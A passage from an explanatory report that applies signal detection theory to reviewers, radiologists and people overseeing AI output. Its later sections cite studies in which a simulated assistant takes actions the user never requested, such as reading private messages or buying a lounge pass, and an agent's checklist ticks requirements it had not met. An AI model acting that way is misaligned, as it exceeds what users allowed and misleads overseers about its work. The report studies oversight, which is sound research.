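If errors are as common as clean reports and both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the neutral threshold is best. Otherwise the threshold should move away from neutral, and further for a reviewer with a low d′, whose suspicions are weaker evidence. If the humps have some other shape, the best operating point on a smooth, bowed ROC curve is where the curve's slope equals the quantity in square brackets.

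Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 1,000 reports, of which 50 (5%) are flawed. The table shows the best threshold for four different costs of a miss, and what happens to the reports at each threshold.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Errors missed | Clean reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.96 | 44 of 50 | 3 of 950 |
| 5 | +0.89 | 28 of 50 | 48 of 950 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 11 of 50 | 225 of 950 |
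| 100 | −1.11 | 2 of 50 | 608 of 950 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold makes the reviewer miss almost nine errors in ten, because a lower one would add more false alarms than hits. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio almost exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the best threshold is close to neutral. So a low hit rate doesn't show that a reviewer's threshold is wrong unless we also know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

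### The novice and the expert at 5% prevalence

In the earlier example, the novice and the expert had the same d′ but different thresholds, and half of the reports they reviewed were flawed. Suppose they now review 2,000 reports, 100 flawed and 1,900 clean, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. The novice still catches 84 errors and the expert 60, but the novice now raises 589 false alarms and the expert 209.

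The expert is now correct on about 88% of reports and the novice on about 70%. The expert also scored higher at 10% prevalence. Only 12% of the novice's objections are right, down from 73%, and 22% of the expert's, down from 85%. Authors who receive these objections may conclude that both reviewers have become careless, even though only the share of reports with errors has changed.

### Rare targets and missed targets

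People's hit and false-alarm rates change with prevalence. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for tools in crowded pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, adds that false alarms fell as misses rose, as they would under a stricter threshold. When targets were very common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

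The rarity of a particular kind of target may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-search game with 78 forbidden items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

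The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). It covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of around 50% and one of 30% or less, usually 2% to 5%. Thresholds were stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations. (These standard deviations measure variation between people and are not the units of d′.) Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not significant.

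The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, perhaps because small studies that found little went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

### Stopping the search too soon

A reviewer who expects no errors may also stop looking sooner. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that prevalence moves both the threshold of evidence a person needs to call an item a target and a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before answering "no target". In their experiment, c and the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence, but d′ did not.

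Accept-or-reject verdicts don't show which of these two thresholds has moved. A reviewer who reads only half of each report will see fewer errors and fewer sound passages that look wrong, so hits and false alarms both fall, as they would under a stricter threshold for rejecting a report. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record reading time or which parts reviewers looked at.

Early quitting can't be the whole explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who monitored a moving display continuously, so there were no separate searches to abandon. The participants still missed more of the rare targets.

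*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) suggests a simpler cause, that people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. Twenty people searched for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. The ten who could not correct their answers missed 10% of tools when half the searches contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after corrections they missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same prevalences. Their increase in misses as tools became rarer was not statistically significant, but a group of ten is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared.

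Slips of this kind are a problem in fast tasks. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Someone who has spent 20 minutes on a report is unlikely to approve it by reflex.

### What reviewers learn about their own mistakes

People can also become more willing to flag something when it is rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they became stricter about what counted as blue. Without this feedback, the same people became laxer and called more of the in-between dots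 blue. d′ was largely unchanged in both conditions.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track whatever they can observe. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and try to make fewer of them. People who get no feedback notice only that they keep saying "no", so they compensate by saying "yes" more often.

In the meta-analysis, too, thresholds shifted further towards strictness when people got feedback after every answer. But a lack of feedback doesn't reliably make people lax when they have to search for the target. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and misses still tripled. Caruso and colleagues describe two recent studies, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells, in which thresholds hardly moved without feedback. Document reviewers often hear about their false alarms, because authors complain, but may never hear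 about their misses. That could push them towards strictness even more than full feedback does, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Getting worse over a long session

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as a session goes on, which psychologists call vigilance decline. This is separate from the prevalence effect, in which reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, which people miss if their attention wanders for a moment. An X-ray or a report stays in view until the reader moves on.

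Experiments can easily mix up the two effects, because testing people on rare targets takes many more items. Fleck and Mitroff used 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence but only 200 at 50%. They offered a break after every 200 displays. Half the participants did the conditions in reverse order, and the order made no systematic difference to the results.

A decline in detections over time can come from a change of threshold, as it usually does for the quality-control inspectors mentioned earlier. One possible reason is that people start a session expecting more errors than they find and, as they learn the true rate, require more evidence before flagging an error. A break would help with tiredness but wouldn't change what a reviewer has learned about how rare errors are. To measure decline separately from this learning, researchers should keep prevalence constant, give people time to get used to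 it, and then compare hits, false alarms and time spent on early and late items.

### Attempts at a cure

Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, splitting the display in two, and making people wait before answering. Filming people improved detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Asking people which item looked most like a target did remove the gap, but they then had to pick an item from every display, even those without a target. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the gap came back.

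Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in a 2007 paper. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. False alarms also rose, so at least part of the gain came from a laxer threshold. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar test on airport screeners, who examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Their detection improved in the fourth set, where threats were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

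Planted targets can also be scattered through the work. Airports in many countries do this with software that projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection of the ordinary Ts, whether the added displays came in one burst or were spread out. False alarms did not rise significantly, which the researchers take as a sign of better sensitivity. But false alarms were below 2.2% in every condition, so a modest change of threshold would have been hard to see.

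Their later experiments suggest that planted targets work by making people believe that targets are more common, and that they mainly help people find targets similar to the planted ones. If the same is true of documents, planting wrong totals would help reviewers find wrong totals but not unsupported claims. Having two people screen each case may be simpler, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did no better than this.

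*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) covers another approach, misleading people about their results. In an earlier study, participants became readier to report a target after researchers told them that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. An employer could loosen reviewers' thresholds more honestly by telling them how much harm a miss does, although they may not adjust by the right amount. These methods are worth using only if the current threshold is too strict for the real prevalence and the harm each kind of error does.

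### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report the most realistic test of the prevalence effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case as they read. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers.

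| Setting | Cancers missed | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The difference in misses between the clinic and the laboratory was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. d′ was also lower in the clinic, which a change of threshold can't explain under the equal-variance model. Radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, but only one person read each case there, so the gap in d′ could be due to chance.

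Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that radiologists in the clinic believed they were deciding about real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic. They also explain that an experiment varying only prevalence is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

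A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should raise c by about 3 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, according to the formula for the best threshold, if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. The radiologists raised theirs by only 0.44. Their clinical threshold would be the best one if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. For their laboratory threshold, the figure is less than 2. If a missed cancer is more than 80 times as bad, they were too strict in the clinic, even though they were far laxer than would be best if the two errors were equally bad.

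A laboratory study can therefore give a poor estimate of how many errors people will miss at work. It may be better at showing which of two people or methods is more accurate. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur's team in which the AUC did not change with prevalence, although a later analysis of the same data found that confidence ratings did change.

### A limit on recalls

Screening programmes often move the threshold directly by setting targets for the share of women that radiologists call back for more tests. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) had five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists could recall as many women as they liked in the first session, no more than 30 in the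 second, and no more than 20 in the third. The table gives the median for the five readers. The location score is JAFROC, which requires marks in the right place, and d′ and c are calculated from the median rates.

| Limit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC | Location score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.72 | +0.02 |
| 15% of cases | 65% | 8% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.79 | +0.51 |
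| 10% of cases | 55% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.77 | +0.76 |

Hit rate and AUC fell significantly, and Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues concluded that the limit had reduced the radiologists' performance. But d′ hardly changed, which suggests that the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before and had only become less willing to report a cancer.

The AUC fell because of how the study collected ratings. The radiologists rated only the cases they recalled, so all the others tied for the lowest rating. A tighter limit put more cancers into that tie, and any suspicion the radiologists had about them went unrecorded. With so few ratings left, the AUC was close to the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, within 0.03 in all 15 readings. An AUC is independent of the threshold only if people rate every item, including the ones they accept.

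The location score did not change significantly (p = 0.40), but it was lower with the 10% limit than with no limit for four of the five radiologists. The fifth radiologist's score rose from 0.59 to 0.73. This radiologist tended to mark a cancer on only one of the two X-ray views, which the scoring treated as missing half of it. All five radiologists did the sessions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results.

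With no limit, the radiologists recalled a median of 25% of cases, compared with the Australian standard of 10% for a first screening. They knew that no patient would be affected, may have expected more cancers than usual, and had no earlier images for comparison. As in the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists seem to have used a laxer threshold in the laboratory than they would at work.

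Whether such a limit is a good idea depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. In this test set, the 10% limit meant five more missed cancers and about 25 fewer false alarms, or five fewer false alarms for each extra cancer missed. In a real programme with four cancers per 1,000 women, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean about 140 fewer false alarms for each extra cancer missed.

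### Is the review worth its cost?

A d′ of 1.5 doesn't say whether it is worth having someone review the reports. The alternative is to accept every report unread, which costs p × cost of a miss per report. Subtracting the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes and the cost of the reading itself leaves

net benefit per report = p × hit rate × cost of a miss − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm − cost of reading.

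The table gives the total cost of mistakes for the 2,000 reports at 5% prevalence, excluding the cost of reading. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Who reviews | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expert | 249 | 609 | 1,009 |
| Novice | 605 | 749 | 909 |

The expert and the novice have the same d′, but the best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, both reviewers do more harm than good. The expert is better than no reviewer once a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the novice is better than the expert from about 16 times. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the expert could cut his total harm from 1,009 to 909, the same as the novice's, by also rejecting the "possibly flawed" reports.

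Suppose a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, and a false alarm wastes half an hour of an author's time. The expert then saves the equivalent of about 15 minutes per report at his original threshold, so the review is worthwhile only if he can read a report in less time than that, assuming his time is worth as much as the author's. A more sensitive reviewer can save less if his threshold is badly placed. With a d′ of 2 and the threshold that would be best if misses and false alarms were equally harmful, he would catch only 32% of the errors and save about 9 minutes per report.

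People often disagree about how bad a missed error is, and some errors may be worse to miss than others. But they may not need an exact figure to choose a reviewer. If everyone agrees that a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the novice is a better choice than the expert at his original threshold.

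## What have studies of people checking AI output measured?

Studies of people checking AI output often report only how many errors people missed or how often their verdicts were right. Neither figure separates sensitivity from threshold. Four studies include enough detail to calculate both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In these, people rejected 44% to 60% of flawed outputs and at most 15% of clean ones. None of them compares experts with novices.

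### Human oversight as error detection

The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, such as some medical ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this oversight works only if people reliably detect the system's errors, and they propose studying it with signal detection theory. Separating sensitivity from response bias helps because the remedies differ. An overseer who can't see how the system reached its answer may need better information, while one who notices warning signs but doesn't act on them may need a lower threshold for reporting errors.

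Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, which are harder to study because researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an AI system shortlists exactly those who are qualified, 50 men and 30 women. This is unfair if the system should shortlist the same share of each group, but fair if it should treat equally qualified people alike. A reviewer who objects scores a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. Since d′ measures how well reviewers apply the researchers' chosen standard, reviewers need to know which one it is.

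A reviewer in this example can't see the difference between the groups in any single decision, so they would have to judge whole batches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about oversight that uses data collected over days or weeks. A study would need many batches, some fair and some unfair, to produce even one hit rate and one false-alarm rate.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish error detection from two other forms of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, in which people reject bad outputs and rely on good ones well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. For synergy, false alarms matter as much as misses, because each one rejects a good output.

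### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI usually write about "reliance" rather than hits and false alarms. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output (a miss), and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one (a false alarm). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs (correct rejections) and rejecting incorrect ones (hits).

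A study that measures only overreliance therefore has the same problem as one that measures only the hit rate. The invented expert, who accepted 40% of the flawed reports, would score as far more overreliant than the novice, who accepted 16%, although their d′ is almost the same. If a warning label reduces overreliance and increases under-reliance, it may only have moved people's thresholds. Combining the two into a single score for appropriate reliance doesn't solve this, because the share of outputs that people handle correctly is percent correct, which also depends on the threshold.

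A miss rate also can't show that people accepted wrong outputs because they trusted the AI too much, as the word "overreliance" suggests. Someone who distrusts the AI and checks every step will still accept a wrong output if they can't see the error.

Papers also differ in what they call a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate as the share of incorrect advice that they accept. Accepting a wrong output, which is a miss when the task is to detect errors, then becomes a false alarm, or "false positive". With H and F for the usual hit and false-alarm rates, this paper's hit rate is 1 − F and its false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), its sensitivity is

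d′ = z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F).

Studies can treat either errors or correct advice as the signal. Both codings give the same d′, but c changes sign. A positive c means reluctance to object if errors are the signal, and reluctance to accept if correct advice is the signal. A reader who compares c across papers without checking the coding could mistake a trusting group for a sceptical one.

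*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) uses "false positive" in another sense, to mean an AI rating that is too high. Its 51% "catch rate" for false positives is therefore a hit rate for one kind of error.

### Do people object too rarely?

Four studies give both error rates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge a web-browsing agent's answers, using two interfaces. Dong and colleagues had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave 131 people mock AI advice on classifying images and told some to be sceptical of it. Yan had people allow or block a simulated assistant's actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The table covers the 34 who decided on every action.

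The d′ and c values pool all the judgments in each group, as if one person had made them. This usually makes d′ slightly too low when people have different thresholds. The first two rows use the log-linear correction because one of the rates is zero. The last column gives the threshold that would minimize mistakes if misses and false alarms were equally bad, calculated from the equal-variance formula and each study's share of flawed outputs.

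| Study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, existing interface | 54% | 8% | 1.38 | +0.59 | 0 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | 54% | 0% | 2.15 | +0.98 | 0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | +0.72 | +0.99 |
| Peters and Scharlau, neutral instructions | 54% | 14% | 1.17 | +0.49 | +1.16 |
| Peters and Scharlau, sceptical instructions | 56% | 15% | 1.19 | +0.45 | +1.15 |
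| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | +0.66 | +0.25 |

Every value of c is positive, so people in all four studies were reluctant to object. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, people should have been even more reluctant in the studies of image advice and teaching videos, where most outputs were clean. They should have been less reluctant in the other two, where flawed outputs were common. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is at work, people in all four studies may have objected too rarely.

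The teaching-video study has the most informative design of the four because it used ratings. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect and rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the changes.

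The researchers removed planted errors that could not be clearly judged from the videos, which left 26 planted errors and 80 clean scores. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as rejecting the AI's score, the experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The AUC was 0.77.

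A d′ of 1.13 predicts an AUC of 0.79 if suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width. If detection is all-or-none, the same hit and false-alarm rates imply that the experts found 38% of the errors with certainty, which predicts an AUC of 0.69. The observed AUC is close to the first prediction, with a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.80, so the experts probably had some suspicion of errors that they didn't reject. The test isn't conclusive, because experts may give middling ratings to errors they have found. With a neutral threshold, they would catch about 71% of the errors and raise false alarms on 29% of the clean scores, which for this set means about seven more errors caught and 15 more false alarms.

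Some of the false alarms may have been fair objections, because Dong and colleagues counted a score as clean if it was within one point of the answer key, and an expert could reasonably disagree with such a score. One researcher wrote the key after reading the AI's comments and the experts' ratings and discussion, but the AUC hardly changed when Dong and colleagues replaced this key with several versions of the experts' consensus. A larger limitation is that they left six scores that the AI had got wrong by itself out of the analysis. The study therefore shows how well experts detect planted errors, and the AI's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

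### When approval isn't a miss

The answer key is a more serious problem in the permission study. Yan recruited people who did not work in the software industry and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and budgeting. The assistant's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or blocked each action blocked 59.7% of the unrequested actions (142 of 238) and 5.9% of the required ones.

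These rates separate sensitivity from threshold only if people were trying to identify unrequested actions, but they were asked whether to allow each action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many of the thirty may have noticed that the user hadn't requested the call and still thought it was a good idea. Excluding the call raises the hit rate from 60% to 68% and d′ from 1.81 to about 2.0. To measure detection, researchers would also need to ask people whether the user had requested each action.

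The study's two other groups show how automation can make people's error rates hard to work out. For one group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the 11 required actions and referred the other three, along with all seven unrequested actions, to the person for approval. People blocked 54% of the unrequested actions and about 11% of the required actions referred to them. Overall, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead. The remaining 3.1% is about half the false-alarm rate of the people who were asked to approve every action, but it counts eight actions that people had no chance to block. The 11% isn't directly comparable with that group's rate either, because the three referred actions may have been the ones that looked most suspicious.

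The third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions referred to them. This design blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. The difference from the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but it can't be separated into differences in sensitivity and threshold, because each person's rules determined which requests they later saw.

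### Do interfaces and warnings improve detection?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a new interface would help people find an AI agent's mistakes. The existing interface listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. The new one added a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the assumptions the agent had made, both linked to the evidence. Each of the 12 participants judged four answers in each interface, two right and two wrong. They could use a web browser and had about five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the existing interface and 77% with the new one.

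The paper does not report hit and false-alarm rates for this experiment, but readers can work them out from its table of confidence ratings. People made 48 judgments with each interface, so accuracies of 73% and 77% mean 35 and 37 correct judgments. The table has an entry for right answers that people wrongly rejected with the existing interface, but none for the new one. That entry gives a mean confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits exactly two judgments, one rated 1 and the other 2. This gives the following counts.

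| Interface | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 35 of 48 |
| New | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 37 of 48 |

These counts also reproduce the average confidence the paper reports for each interface. People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old one, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

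Those two judgments raise d′ from 1.38 to 2.15, an apparently substantial gain in sensitivity, and c from +0.59 to +0.98. If one of the two false alarms had occurred with the new interface instead, the results for the two interfaces would be identical. Even if the interface had no effect on false alarms, both would fall under the same interface about half the time. The design can separate sensitivity from threshold, but 24 judgments of each kind are too few to show whether either changed.

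The confidence ratings suggest that the new interface may have done harm. With the existing interface, people who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for people who accepted a right one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones, so confidence no longer helped to identify which accepted answers were wrong. This is possibly because the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it had not. Each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgments. The clearest benefit of the new interface was speed. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with it, compared with 271 seconds with the existing interface.

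An earlier experiment in the same paper compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Another 12 people caught 9 of 23 errors with the flowchart, 12 with the text and 15 with the checklist. In 12 judgments of right answers per summary, they failed to accept the answer once with the flowchart, twice with the text and never with the checklist. With the log-linear correction, d′ is 0.93 for the flowchart, 0.92 for the text and 2.14 for the checklist, so the text produced more hits than the flowchart but no higher sensitivity. However, each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the agent got only one of the three right. The checklist may have had the easiest tasks, so the results can't show whether the summaries caused the differences.

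*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how people confirm or reject information extracted by an AI system. The first experiment varied the information people received before they began, and the second varied how the display presented information during the task. Both changes significantly affected error detection.

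Many chatbots display a warning that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau tested a similar warning. Their participants classified 216 images, either photographs that might be fake or abstract shapes with hidden rules. They did this first alone and later with advice that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, but only 45% of the time in the middle. Beforehand, the researchers told 61 participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice, and gave the other 70 neutral instructions.

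The d′ in this paper measures how well people classified the images. It rose from 0.95 when they worked alone to 1.83 when they had AI advice. Much of this rise reflects the quality of the advice, since d′ was 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. A person who copied every piece of advice would also have a high d′, without detecting any AI errors.

The paper's counts can measure error detection if rejecting wrong advice is treated as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm. The cautious group rejected 56% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice, compared with 54% and 14% for the neutral group. The warning therefore had almost no effect on sensitivity or threshold. It appeared only before the task, and Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce overreliance.

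The recoded threshold also measures how far people deferred to the advice. Suppose someone ignores the advice and classifies 70% of the images correctly. With only two categories, this person rejects 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, so their c is 0. Both groups had a c of nearly +0.5, so they gave the advice considerable weight. This wasn't a mistake in itself, because about four-fifths of the advice was right.

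Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations can change people's thresholds without significantly changing their sensitivity. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people had no AI help, three groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and another group could explore evidence from the AI but saw no recommendation. The threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than among people with no help, while the group that saw only evidence did not differ significantly from people with no help.

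This experiment does separate sensitivity from threshold, but it measures them for solving the puzzle, not for detecting the AI's errors. A hit meant correctly saying that a theme was present, whatever the AI had recommended. The lower c therefore means people needed less evidence to say "present". It doesn't show that they accepted more wrong recommendations. If the AI recommended "present" more often than people would have said it themselves, following its recommendations could lower c. Measuring error detection would require separate results for right and wrong recommendations, as in the image study.

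### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI output without changing their own ratings. In the teaching-video study, experts could revise their own score after checking each AI score. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct.

But this inaction isn't necessarily a failure of oversight, because the experts had already scored the videos themselves. One who spotted a wrong AI score often had good reason to leave their own score alone. Inaction would matter more in a workplace where the AI's output takes effect unless someone stops it. A study of that situation should record both whether reviewers notice an error and whether they stop it from taking effect.

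In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed each step from checking an agent's work to fixing it. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in the rest it contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

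Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required checks. But in only 40 did they test something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading the code directly. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, was between doing some further checking and testing something relevant. For example, rerunning the example supplied with the task may reveal nothing about a requirement that the example doesn't cover.

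The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

This study can't separate sensitivity from threshold. It included 72 tasks with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people disputed that code or changed it unnecessarily. Without this false-alarm rate, several of their findings are hard to interpret. For example, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions. They may have learned to check better or become more suspicious of everything. One participant reported checking more thoroughly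 because the results suggested that the tasks contained a trap. The share of cases with a relevant test rose from 50% to 63%, which would suggest better checking, but the rise was not statistically significant.

The same doubt applies to the effect of a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A failure may briefly lower people's thresholds, and a success may raise them again. That would fit how people learn from feedback how common errors are, but testing it would require data on false alarms in the clean tasks. The 1 of 11 result also comes from only six people.

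### Experts and novices

The coding study provides the most direct comparison of skill levels. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Knowing more Python plausibly helps people find and repair defects. But the advanced programmers may also have been quicker to suspect the agent, and the hit rate alone doesn't rule this out. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents was not significantly associated with fixing defects.

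Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. If this also held for detecting AI errors, experts would catch more errors than novices and raise fewer false alarms. However, the participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, not professionals and beginners in a field. In other studies, experts and novices did have different thresholds. Fingerprint examiners were both more sensitive and more cautious than novices, and police investigators were more willing than students to believe a confession.

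The four studies that report both error rates on AI output also cannot show whether experts detect errors better than novices, because none of them recruited both groups to judge the same outputs. The people who checked the agent's answers all worked for a technology firm, and those who checked the teaching-video ratings all had teaching experience. The image study used students and online participants, and the permission study excluded people who worked in software. Comparing the groups across studies would not help, because a difference in d′ could come from differences in the errors they had to find.

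## How should the test material and answer key be built for agent output?

To compare experts with novices, researchers need to have both groups review the same outputs and score everyone with the same answer key. The key is harder to write for an agent's work than for an X-ray, because one mistake can span many steps of a log and some mistakes are omissions.

### Matching the format to the task

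| What people review | What they do | What counts as a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Accept or reject it and rate their confidence | An answer without an error |
| A long report, code change or action log | Mark and rate each suspected error, then accept or reject the whole | A report, change or log without an error |
| Two rival outputs | Choose the flawed one | The other output in the pair |
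| An agent at work | Raise an alarm when something looks wrong | No natural unit |

Reviewers do not need to mark where the error is in a single answer, because it can only be in one place. In longer work, they should mark where they think the errors are, and researchers can turn those marks into FROC scores. Forced choice suits people whose job is to pick between rival outputs, provided that exactly one of each pair is flawed. If both might be flawed, people should rate each output separately.

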